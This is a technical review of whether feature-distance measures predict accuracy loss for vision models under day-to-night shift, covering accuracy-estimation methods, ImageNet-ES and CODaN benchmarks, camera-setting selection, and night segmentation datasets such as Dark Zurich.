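In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether a relation between feature distance and lost accuracy learned from artificial image changes also holds for natural ones. For each of 12 ImageNet networks, they fitted a line to this relation using images with artificial noise, weather and digital damage. They then used the line to predict accuracy on other artificial damage, mostly blur, and on six natural test sets, which included new photographs, video frames and sketches.

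They compared the distances with a simpler measure, the difference of confidences (DoC). A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer, and DoC is its average confidence on familiar images minus its average on new ones. The table gives the mean error of each measure's predictions in percentage points.

| Prediction based on | New artificial damage | Natural test sets |
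|---|---|---|
| Assuming no loss | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Distance between means | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Average confidence, taken as the accuracy | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Fréchet distance predicted lost accuracy as well as DoC on artificial damage, but had more than twice DoC's error on natural test sets. It was still far better than assuming no loss. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines to the natural sets and predicted the artificial damage, Fréchet distance did better than DoC. Its errors on two groups of damage were 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for DoC.

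A team without labelled night images would have to predict in the weak direction, from artificial to natural, by fitting its line to daytime images that it had darkened itself. Such images usually lack the street lamps, glare and thinner traffic of a real night. None of the natural test sets consisted of night images, so the size of the error at night is unknown.

Guillory and colleagues found that Fréchet distance and the distance between means barely correlated with lost accuracy when they pooled all 12 networks, but correlated much more strongly for ResNet-18 alone. A distance may therefore help to rank several nights by how much accuracy one detector loses, but it is a poor way to choose between detectors.

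The same network can have very different accuracy on two test sets that are almost equally far from its training images. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 on small photographs with artificial damage. Two test sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training images, yet accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other.

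The overall correlation can be strong despite errors of that size. Making almost any kind of damage more severe raises the distance and lowers accuracy, so the two will correlate strongly across a collection that runs from mild to severe damage. This can happen even if the distance is a poor guide to which kind of damage lowers accuracy most.

The closest of these experiments to night driving is by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection*. As the time of day, weather and season changed, they measured the distance between the means of a detector's features, the difference between their covariances, and a Wasserstein distance averaged over random one-dimensional projections. They found a correlation between feature distance and detection accuracy, and propose retraining the detector only when the distance passes a threshold.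 Deciding when to retrain is less demanding than predicting a score, since a false alarm wastes only some computing time. But a correlation across time of day, weather and season together doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from darkness.

### Estimates from the model's answers

Several newer methods estimate accuracy from a model's predictions instead of a distance between features. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents one for object detectors, which propose many overlapping boxes and then discard most of them. The method measures how well the discarded boxes agree with the ones the detector keeps, and how confident it was in them. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues fitted the method to artificially damaged images from all but one of their source datasets and tested it on unaltered images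 from the remaining one, repeating this for each source. The sources included ExDark and EuroCity Persons, a street dataset with day and night images.

Averaged over all the sources, the error was 4.6 points of mAP for cars and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.3 and 6.0 for a method based on average confidence. The error on dark photographs could be larger. Yoo and colleagues argue that feature distance alone cannot predict detection accuracy, because accuracy also depends on object size, clutter and how much objects hide each other. That is plausible, but they did not include a feature distance in their comparison.

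In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each image slightly several times and check whether the detector's boxes stay in the same place. In controlled comparisons on two datasets, their score agreed with standard label-based measures more than 90% of the time. The approach could be weaker at night, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every version leaves no box to compare.

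*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) blends a classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and uses the blend in place of labels to estimate the classifier's accuracy. It reports better estimates than earlier methods across many datasets. On dark images, the method's success would depend on how well the larger model performs.

None of this work establishes whether feature distance predicts lost accuracy at night. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change. Some methods assume that the mix of cases has changed, and others that the data have deteriorated. Both happen at night, because the streets are emptier and the images are worse.

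Recent results from outside vision give no reason to assume that feature distance predicts lost accuracy. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on the output of unfamiliar language models. All three distances it tried correlated negatively with lost performance, so the detectors tended to lose less on text further from their training data. For Fréchet distance, the rank correlations were −0.37 and −0.32, and either could be due to chance.

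### Night pedestrians in EuroCity Persons

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* reports both feature distances and detection scores for night images. The researchers used three image generators to turn 4,266 daytime street images from EuroCity Persons into night scenes, keeping the original pedestrian labels. They measured how far each generated set was from the dataset's real night images, using FID and a Wasserstein distance in the features of YOLOv8, an object detector. They then fine-tuned two other detectors on each set and tested them on real night images.

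The detection score is the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over nine levels of false alarms. Lower is better.

| Images used for further training | FID | Wasserstein distance | Miss rate, Pedestron | Miss rate, YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (daytime training only) | – | 34.8 | 20% | 19% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 64.1 | 31.8 | 37% | 29% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 38.4 | 37.4 | 21% | 21% |
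| Contrastive-SDXL (the study's own) | 22.6 | 11.3 | 16% | 18% |
| Real night images | – | 5.6 | 14% | 16% |

The top row shows the Wasserstein distance between real day and real night images, and the bottom row shows the distance between two separate groups of real night images.

FID ranks the three generators in the same order as both detectors' miss rates do. The Wasserstein distance swaps the last two, even though it uses features from a detector. By that measure, InstructPix2Pix's images are slightly closer to real night images than unaltered daytime images are, but training on them raised Pedestron's miss rate from 20% to 37%.

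The agreement with FID also did not hold in every test. The study tested a version of Contrastive-SDXL without the training term that discourages needless changes to images already taken at night. Its images had an FID of 27.4 and a Wasserstein distance of 12.0, both well below CycleGAN-Turbo's, but YOLO26 missed slightly more pedestrians after training on them than after training on CycleGAN-Turbo's (21.9% against 21%). Pedestron missed fewer (17% against 21%), so the YOLO26 result may be chance.

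A realistic night image is a bad training example if the generator has erased or moved a pedestrian, because the original label is then wrong. Neither distance measures this. The comparison between generators was also uneven. Contrastive-SDXL was trained on EuroCity Persons, while the other two ran with their default settings. InstructPix2Pix also shrank the images from 1920 × 1024 pixels to 576 × 320, so small pedestrians would have lost detail however realistic the darkness was.

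These rankings concern which pictures make good training material, not how much accuracy a fixed detector loses at night. For that loss, the study gives only one distance, 34.8, and results for two detectors. Pedestron's miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night, and YOLO26's rose from 15% to 19%. The distance was computed with a third network, so it is the same for both detectors and can't explain why Pedestron lost more accuracy than YOLO26.

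### Collapsed features and swapped classes

The broken network described earlier gives every image the same feature vector and so has no feature gap, but its poor daytime accuracy would make the fault obvious. Partial collapse is harder to notice because a network can work well by day and give similar feature vectors only to unfamiliar images.

*Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) describes this mechanism in networks that detect faults on power lines. When a network moved to a new location flags most normal signals as faults, it maps those signals to a compact region of its feature space, which can lower the MMD even though the error is large. Across 56 transfers between locations, MMD had no consistent relation to the error rate. The transfers shared networks and locations, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent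 tests would.

The same could happen in the dark if a detector's responses to pedestrians, cyclists and empty road all became weak and similar. The features of night images would then lie close together, possibly near the middle of the day features, where the distance between the two sets could be modest.

The feature distance can be zero even when a model is right about every image by day and wrong about every image at night. Suppose a feature is +1 for bicycles and −1 for cars by day, and darkness reverses the signs. If there are equal numbers of each, the feature has the same distribution by day and at night, but every answer at night is wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a similar case with perfectly aligned features, where the error on the new data rises as the error on the original data falls. A complete swap is unlikely on a real street,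 but smaller ones are easy to imagine, for instance if a dark van took on the features of the gap between two parked cars.

### Scene content and composition

A distance between unpaired sets also responds to what the pictures show. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found a way to divide the Fréchet distance among directions in feature space. They treat it as the cost of moving one bell-shaped cloud of features onto another, with T(x) as the place where point x ends up. The share belonging to a direction w is

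FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

The shares of any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Lee and Kim looked for the directions with the largest shares and named each one by comparing it with concepts such as "brightness" or "a single clean subject".

They applied this to images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and real photographs from COCO. The FID between the two sets was 14.6. One of the 2,048 feature directions accounted for 24.0% of that distance, and it mostly reflected how simple the composition was. The generated images tended to show single objects, while COCO has more cluttered scenes. The next direction, a mixture of brightness, weather, crowding and indoor or outdoor setting, accounted for only 3.8%. With DINOv2 features, the leading direction also mostly reflected composition and accounted for 14.0% of the distance.

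These shares do not carry over to day and night photographs, where brightness would surely account for a larger share. The names are also approximate, especially for the brightness mixture, which the concepts matched only loosely. But composition changes after dark, as it did on the route Rößle and colleagues drove. Some of the distance between day and night sets would come from emptier streets, which might make detection easier. Dividing a day-night distance in this way would show how much of it comes from such changes.

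### Directions the classifier ignores

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that features often carry information that distinguishes two sets of images but has no bearing on the label. A network might record that the sky is black without using this to find pedestrians. In the earlier example of the bicycle and the car, the squared Fréchet distance from day is 1 for night A, where the network fails, and 64 for night B, where it makes no mistakes.

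Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far apart the classes are in the new images, without comparing them with the old ones. They group the images by the network's own predictions and compute

S = log( Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1) )

where k is the number of classes, mⱼ is the number of images assigned to class j, μⱼ is the mean of their features and μ is the mean of all the features. Night B gets the same score as day, log 2 or about 0.69, because the bicycle and the car are as far apart as before. In night A the separation is zero and the score falls to minus infinity, so this measure ranks the two nights correctly.

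On artificially damaged images from TinyImageNet, the score, S, accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 85% for an earlier method. But it can be misleading in low light. If every feature shrank to a third of its size, S would fall by about 2.2 even if all the predictions stayed the same.

Training the encoder on night data does not ensure that feature distance predicts lost accuracy. *Towards Robust Event-based Networks for Nighttime via Unpaired Day-to-Night Event Translation* (2024) generates night data for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. FID computed with a network trained without night data gave good scores to generated data with far too much background noise. Computing FID with a network trained to tell day from night corrected this. Such a network can judge whether data look like night, but the features that best separate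 night from day may be ones that a pedestrian detector never uses.

### The missing test of lighting alone

None of these studies isolates lighting. Deng and Zheng changed backgrounds and shapes along with brightness, Doan and colleagues let weather and season vary along with the time of day, and the day and night images in EuroCity Persons show different streets and people. Baek and colleagues kept the scene fixed by photographing a screen, but the out-of-distribution scores tested on those photographs detect unusual images and do not predict how much accuracy a model loses.

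Researchers could test this properly with the paired datasets described earlier, by comparing one trained detector's features and score on the same scenes at several light levels. A correlation between feature distance and lost accuracy would prove little by itself, since both would grow as the light faded. A stricter test would compare two sets of dark images that lie equally far from the daytime ones for different reasons, such as noise in one set and a colour cast in the other, and check whether the detector loses the same amount of accuracy on both.

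## Image classification tests

Classification is the simplest task for measuring the day-night gap because each picture has one correct label, but the common tests measure different things. CODaN contains different photographs for day and night. ImageNet-C contains finished pictures that a program has altered. ImageNet-ES and its successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contain new photographs of existing pictures, taken in a dark room with controlled lamps. The table compares what each test holds fixed and which parts of real darkness it includes.

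| | CODaN | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object and viewpoint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same source of pictures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real change in lighting | Yes | No | Yes, but on a glowing screen | Yes |
| Real sensor noise from low light | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real night scenes | Yes | No | No | No |

### CODaN

Lengyel and colleagues built CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night) to test networks trained without night images. It has 1,000 training and 50 validation photographs for each of ten object classes, all taken by day. It also has separate day and night test sets. The researchers cropped every photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and left out any that showed objects of more than one class.

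CODaN's photographs come from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark. ExDark has only low-light photographs, so it can contribute to the night test but not to the training set or the day test. The source of the photographs therefore changes along with the light, which could raise or lower accuracy at night. ExDark mostly shows whole objects, which may be easier to name, but a network may also do worse on photographs collected differently from those it was trained on. A second day test, drawn from a source not used in training, would show how much of CODaN's 32-point gap is due to the change of source.

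The reported size of the test sets varies. The paper that introduced CODaN gives 300 photographs per class for each time of day, or 3,000 by day and 3,000 at night. *CODaN*, the public release of the dataset (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2023), lists 2,500 of each, as do Luo and colleagues. The smaller figure matches the release's total of 1,550 photographs per class, which leaves room for only 250 per class in each test set. The figure of 300 may be a slip, since the original paper also describes an experiment on computer-rendered objects with 300 test images per class. The difference has little effect on the results, because at an accuracy of 48% the sampling error is 1.0 percentage point with 2,500 photographs and 0.9 with 3,000.

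The papers disagree more about the baseline. Lengyel and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-18 scores 48.31% at night, while Luo and colleagues report 53.32% for the same design. This 5-point difference is nearly four times the variation between training runs in the original paper (1.33 points). A slightly different choice of test photographs would explain a point or two at most.

The most likely cause is a difference in how the two groups trained the network, because night accuracy on CODaN is very sensitive to training. In the original experiments, the baseline trained on photographs with random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Without those changes, accuracy fell only from 80.39% to 78.99% by day but from 48.31% to 36.00% at night, which widened the day-night gap from 32 to 43 points. Two networks within 2 points of each other by day can therefore be 12 points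 apart at night, so a smaller difference in training could easily account for 5 points. Lengyel and colleagues also didn't use random cropping, a common way of adding variety to training images.

The choice of baseline affects how much a new method appears to improve accuracy. The colour-invariant layer designed by Lengyel and colleagues scored about 60% at night in both papers, 11.4 points above one baseline and 7.0 above the other.

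Lengyel and colleagues isolated the effect of lighting by using rendered objects. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of three-dimensional models of ten kinds of object under one standard lamp, then tested it on images with weaker, stronger, redder and bluer light. Accuracy dropped quickly as the light moved away from the training condition, so a change in lighting is enough to cause errors even when the images come from the same source. But they trained the network without random colour changes, which probably made it unusually sensitive to lighting, and rendered images lack a real camera's noise and processing.

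### Digital changes to finished pictures

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, is a standard test of robustness to image damage. It applies digital effects such as blur, noise and changes in brightness to existing ImageNet pictures, which is cheaper than taking new photographs. Since the original and altered pictures show the same object from the same viewpoint, any loss of accuracy comes from the alteration.

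As a test of lighting, ImageNet-C leaves out most of the effects of low light on image capture because it changes brightness digitally, after the picture is taken. A digital brightness change adds the same amount to all pixel values or multiplies them by the same factor. Suppose a pixel collected 10,000 photons by day, with a typical error of 100, or 1%. Dividing its value by 100 on a computer also divides the error by 100, so the error is still 1% of the signal. If a hundredth of the light had reached the camera, the pixel would have collected 100 photons with an error of 10, or 10%. The digitally darkened picture is as dark as the real one but has only a tenth of the relative noise. ImageNet-C also includes noise, but it tests noise and brightness changes separately, while real darkness combines noise with dimming.

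Digital brightening is no more realistic, because it cannot reveal the shadow detail that a longer exposure would capture. Darkening a photo with a plain white sky turns the sky plain grey without bringing back the clouds.

A contrast change moves pixel values towards or away from an average. Halving the contrast around a value of 128 turns 60 and 100 into 94 and 114. This halves both the difference between them and the noise, so any program that rescales its input can detect an edge as easily as before. Neither kind of change moves shadows or adds street lamps, and neither reproduces the way a real camera responds to low light, such as by raising its gain, smoothing away more detail or correcting wrongly for the colour of the light.

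Baek and colleagues tested whether training a model to handle digital damage also helps it with real photographs taken under varied light and camera settings. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 several times with different alterations to its training pictures, then tested each version on digitally damaged pictures (ImageNet-C) and real photographs (ImageNet-ES). The milder alterations changed colours and reduced the number of tones. The stronger ones came from DeepAugment and AugMix.

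| Alterations during fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Light digital changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Light and heavy digital changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Photographs from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Photographs from ImageNet-ES, light and heavy digital changes | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with heavy digital changes to the images raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points but lowered the ImageNet-ES score by 1.3. Judged by ImageNet-C alone, the network would have seemed much more robust. Fine-tuning on real photographs from a separate part of ImageNet-ES raised the ImageNet-ES score by 6.2 points and the ImageNet-C score by only 0.8.

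The 1.3-point drop doesn't show that heavy digital changes are harmful, because it is small and the fine-tuning set had only about 1,000 pictures. Baek and colleagues also tested a publicly released ResNet-50 that had been trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from the start. On ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure, it scored 53.3%, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. According to the paper, it had also been trained on a larger set of images, so the digital changes may explain only part of the difference. The safer conclusion is that a gain on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of how well a network will perform under real changes in light and exposure.

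### One picture, many exposures

Baek and colleagues made the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing pictures from TinyImageNet, a part of ImageNet with 200 kinds of object, on a screen. The test set uses 1,000 pictures. With the ceiling lamps on, and again with them off, the camera took five photographs of each picture with automatic exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings. The manual settings combine three ISO values (250 to 16,000), three shutter speeds (a quarter to a thousandth of a second) and three apertures (f/5 to f/16). The widest aperture and slowest shutter together let in about 2,560 times as much light as the narrowest and fastest, so some photographs are too dark or too bright to recognise.

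The table gives the accuracy of some of the networks on the original pictures and on the photographs. The last column is for the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
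| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54.1 percentage points, or 63% of its original accuracy. DINOv2-g, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 142 million unlabeled images, lost 10.4 points, or 11%. OpenCLIP-h, trained on two billion captioned images, also lost relatively little accuracy. Large encoders trained on varied images are thus much less sensitive to exposure than older networks, though the test can't separate the effect of size from that of the training data.

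Most of these losses came from the camera settings. The best manual setting recovered 47.9 of the 54.1 points that ResNet-50 had lost, and the best setting for DINOv2-g recovered 9.9 of 10.4. Photographing a screen was therefore not the main cause, since ResNet-50 lost only 6.2 points at its best setting. The lamps also had little effect. ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with them on and 30.0% with them off, and the difference was between 2.4 and 4.4 points for the four networks that Baek and colleagues compared.

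Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for eight of the eleven networks tested, which is surprising because that average includes very dark and very bright photographs. The camera's light meter may have measured the dark surroundings as well as the screen, making the exposure too long. The best settings for a network were not always the best for people. Some of the photographs that networks classified most accurately looked too light for a person to make out the details, and networks misclassified some that people could easily understand.

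Automatic exposure partly hides the effect of the lamps, because the camera adjusts when the room gets darker. With a fixed manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by as much as 18.2 points. The glowing screen also hides the effect. ImageNet-ES is therefore mainly a test of camera settings. It provides good evidence that bad exposure can reduce a network's accuracy by more than half, but not of how much accuracy a network would lose when the objects themselves are dark.

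### Detecting unfamiliar photographs

Ideally, a system that can't recognise an object in the dark would at least detect that something is wrong. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to do this by scoring how familiar each image is to a network, so that the system can reject images with low scores.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on ImageNet-ES with EfficientNet-B0. The simplest, MSP, uses the network's confidence in its top answer. ODIN also works from the network's answer, while the newer ReAct, ASH and ViM use its features. Researchers usually develop such detectors to reject objects of unknown classes, such as a picture of a fabric given to a network that names animals. In ImageNet-ES, by contrast, the classes are all familiar and only the image quality has changed.

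Detectors' scores for ImageNet-ES photographs spread across the whole range between familiar pictures and pictures of unknown things, so treating all of the photographs as familiar, or all as unfamiliar, would cause many errors. A more useful standard is whether a detector accepts the photographs that the network classifies correctly and rejects the rest. Baek and colleagues applied this standard to each of the 54 combinations of lamps and manual settings, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector accepts most of the correctly classified photographs and few of the others. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently scored higher than ASH and ViM.

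ViM's failure was the most dangerous because its familiarity scores rose as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs from settings at which the network was almost always wrong. Yet it was the best of the five detectors at rejecting unknown objects, so a detector's results on unknown objects do not show how well it will work in bad light. The success of plain confidence fits the results of Guillory and colleagues, who predicted accuracy on natural test sets better from changes in confidence than from feature distances.

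### Printed pictures in dim light

ImageNet-ES Diverse, made for *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, uses printed pictures instead of a glowing screen. The researchers printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them from 28 centimetres away under six lighting conditions, which differ in the strength and direction of two lamps. They used the same automatic and manual settings as before and took 192,000 photographs in all. They left out the condition with both lamps off because the photographs came out black.

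The effect of replacing the screen with prints is clearest at the fastest shutter speed, a thousandth of a second. With a randomly chosen ISO and aperture, ResNet-18 scored 42.5% on photographs of the screen and 0.6% on photographs of the prints, where guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. Even when it could use any of the nine settings with that shutter speed, it reached only 2.9% on the prints, because they reflected too little light for such a short exposure.

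The table shows results for some of the twelve networks in the 2025 paper. The fixed setting is the single manual setting with the best average accuracy across all the networks and both datasets. The Lens method chooses a setting for each picture.

| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Prints, automatic | Prints, fixed setting | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 38.2% | 43.3% |
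| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 45.9% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Average of all twelve | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

With automatic exposure, the networks lost an average of 57 points on the prints and 31 on the screen. Even DINOv2-g lost 32 points on the prints, three times as much as on the screen. The networks ranked in almost the same order on both, so ImageNet-ES indicates fairly well which networks are more robust, but it greatly understates their losses.

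Dim light doesn't explain all of the extra loss. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each lighting condition, using a base-sized version of OpenAI's CLIP. With automatic exposure, the model scored between 34.9% and 39.4% on the prints under the six conditions, compared with 87.6% on the original pictures. Most of that loss came from something present under every lamp setting. Possible causes include bad exposure and changes in colour and detail from printing. To separate these from the effect of light, researchers would need photographs of the same prints in bright, even light with well-chosen camera settings.

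### Choosing the camera's settings

Lens, the method in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, treats poor images as a problem to fix in the camera and leaves the network unchanged. The camera photographs a scene at several settings, and the network classifies every photograph. Lens keeps the photograph x for which the network M is most confident:

confidence(x; M) = max_c softmax(f_M(x))_c

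Here f_M(x) is the network's list of raw scores, one for each class c, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The method needs no labels or further training.

On the screen, Lens raised average accuracy from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6%, compared with 73.4% for the fixed setting. On the prints, it raised accuracy from 34.2% to 59.8%, but the fixed setting reached 58.3%. Most of the improvement on the prints therefore came from avoiding automatic exposure, and adjusting the camera for each picture added only 1.5 percentage points. However, finding the best fixed setting requires labelled photographs from similar conditions, which Lens does not need.

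Out-of-distribution scores worked less well than confidence for choosing settings. On photographs of the screen, ResNet-18 reached 73.8% accuracy when Lens chose the setting by confidence and between 47.2% and 53.4% when it used one of four out-of-distribution scores. Accuracy with a randomly chosen setting was 46.6%.

Confidence is not a perfect guide either, because a network can be confident and wrong. Averaged over the networks, at least one of the 27 settings led to the right answer for 77.3% of the photographed prints, 17.5 points more than Lens achieved. That is a generous upper limit, since a network with 27 attempts at each picture will sometimes be right by luck, yet it still leaves more than a fifth of the prints for which no setting worked. For pictures shown on the screen, the equivalent figure is 95.4%, which is higher than the networks' accuracy on the original pictures.

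Capturing 27 photographs of each scene takes 2.41 seconds, too slow for a moving car or robot. Using only the 18 settings with the shortest exposures cut this to 0.16 seconds. This did not change ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen (73.7%), but lowered it on the prints from 34.6% to 25.1%. Six randomly chosen settings took 0.53 seconds and gave 26.9%. Camera control therefore becomes slower or less accurate in dim light, when it is most needed, because dark scenes need long exposures.

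### Results from 2026

Im and colleagues extend camera control by combining several photographs of each scene. Their method, MVP, uses a version of CLIP with a few extra trained inputs. The camera takes all 27 manual photographs, and MVP keeps the five whose features are most like those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of each. From the five photographs and their copies, it keeps the 3% for which CLIP's predictions are most confident and takes a vote among their predictions to choose the answer.

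| Method with CLIP | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Automatic exposure, best of seven methods that adapt to each test image | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Lens | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

These scores are recent, but DINOv2-g with Lens had already scored higher in 2025, with 93.1% on the screen and 82.9% on the prints. All the encoders in both papers date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

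Digital changes were again no substitute for real ones. Im and colleagues gave the seven adaptation methods extra copies of each automatic photograph with altered brightness, hue and saturation. This lowered the accuracy of all seven by 0.3 to 8.1 points on the screen and changed it by less than one point on the prints.

MVP is also a small test of whether feature distance identifies images that a network can recognise. It scores photograph i by

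Sᵢ = −(1/L) Σ_l ( ‖μ_{i,l} − μ_{s,l}‖² + ‖σ²_{i,l} − σ²_{s,l}‖² )

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the features in layer l, s stands for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and L is the number of layers. A higher score means a smaller distance. Since all 27 photographs show the same picture under the same lamps, differences in content cannot affect the choice.

Feature distance is slightly better than confidence for choosing several photographs. When Im and colleagues chose five photographs by feature distance, accuracy was 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. When they chose by confidence and kept the rest of the method the same, it was 87.0% and 66.8%. Voting with all 27 photographs gave 87.3% and 66.4%, so most of MVP's advantage over Lens comes from having several photographs.

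The choice of layer mattered far more. MVP measures distance in the first three of the encoder's twelve layers. When it used only the last layer, accuracy on the prints fell from 67.3% to 20.0%, well below the 61.9% from choosing five photographs at random. Im and colleagues suggest that the late layers are a less reliable guide to changes in light and camera settings because they respond mainly to meaning. Another possible reason is that the method compares each photograph with an average over many kinds of object. A clear photograph of a dog should produce distinctive late features far from that average, while a nearly black photograph may produce less distinctive ones close to it. Choosing the smallest distance would then favour photographs in which the objects are hardest to recognise.

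## Tests on streets and for finding places

In street tests, a model has to label every pixel, draw a box around each pedestrian or work out where the camera is. People have to supply the correct answers first, and on a dark street this can be as hard as the task itself.

### Labelling night streets

Nighttime Driving, the dataset introduced in *Dark Model Adaptation*, has a test set of 50 labelled night images. The researchers filmed five drives of about two hours through Swiss cities and suburbs, each from daylight into full night, and saved one frame per second. This gave them 35,000 images, although the counts listed for the different times of day add up to 43,750. The difference of 8,750 equals the count listed for each of the three stages of twilight.

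Fifty images are very few for mIoU, which averages over 19 classes taken from the daytime dataset Cityscapes, so each class is worth up to 5.3 points. A class such as bus that appears in two images counts as much as road, which appears in nearly all of them. Published scores also disagree. *Dark Model Adaptation* gives 35.2 for RefineNet, a network trained on Cityscapes, while *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) gives 31.5 for the same public network. The scores for an adapted version differ in the same direction (41.6 against 36.1), so the two papers probably scored the images differently.

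To build the Dark Zurich dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same laps of Zurich several times in a day, from daylight through twilight to night. They paired each dark image with the daytime image whose GPS position was nearest. GPS can be wrong by metres and the traffic changes, so the two images show the same buildings and road but do not line up exactly. The dataset has 8,779 images, including 201 labelled night images (151 for testing and 50 for validation).

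Annotators label each night image in two stages. In the first, they see only the night image and mark the regions whose content they are sure about, and the rest becomes "invalid". In the second, they also see the matching daytime image, which may show that a black area beside the road is a hedge. That area then gets the label "vegetation" but keeps its invalid mark. Annotators leave a margin around such regions because the viewpoints differ slightly. Anything they still cannot identify gets no label and does not affect the score.

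About a quarter of the labelled pixels in Dark Zurich (90.2 million of 366.8 million) are invalid. Nighttime Driving leaves such pixels out of the score. Dark Zurich's labels are fairly reliable. When a second person annotated 20 of the images, the two sets of labels agreed on 93.5% of pixels, and the invalid marks agreed on 95%.

A daytime image of the same place can help annotators identify only things that stay put. A pedestrian standing in deep shadow at night does not appear in the daytime image, so annotators cannot label them. A model's score therefore does not drop when it misses the pedestrian, though for a car that would be the most serious mistake.

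Annotators can make serious mistakes when they label night images without daytime images of the same scenes to compare. BDD100K has 345 night images with a label for every pixel, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in about 70% of them. Annotators had often labelled dark sky as building.

*ACDC* (2021) applies the two-stage method to a larger dataset, which also covers fog, rain and snow.

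| Test set | Labelled night images | Daytime partner | Regions too dark to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nighttime Driving | 50 | None | Left out of the score |
| BDD100K (pixel labels) | 345 | None | Often labelled wrongly |
| Dark Zurich | 201 | Nearest GPS position | Marked invalid, labelled where possible |
| ACDC | 1,006 | Matched by GPS | Marked invalid, labelled where possible |

### Uncertainty-aware IoU

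A car can slow down if its vision system reports that part of the image is unreadable. Ordinary IoU gives no credit for this, because a model has to name a class for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore let models answer "invalid", which a model does wherever its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. For each class, they compute

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TP is the number of pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, FP is the number of pixels from other classes that it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of pixels of the class that it assigns to another class. TI (true invalid) counts pixels of the class that both the model and the annotator mark as invalid. FI (false invalid) counts pixels of the class that the model marks as invalid but the annotator could identify. If the model marks no pixels as invalid, UIoU equals ordinary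 IoU.

Suppose a pavement covers 100 pixels, of which 30 are unreadable. The table compares three ways of handling them.

| Model's answers | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class for every pixel | 66 | 0 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 0.55 |
| "Invalid" for the 30 unreadable pixels and 4 readable ones | 56 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.72 |
| "Invalid" everywhere | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 |

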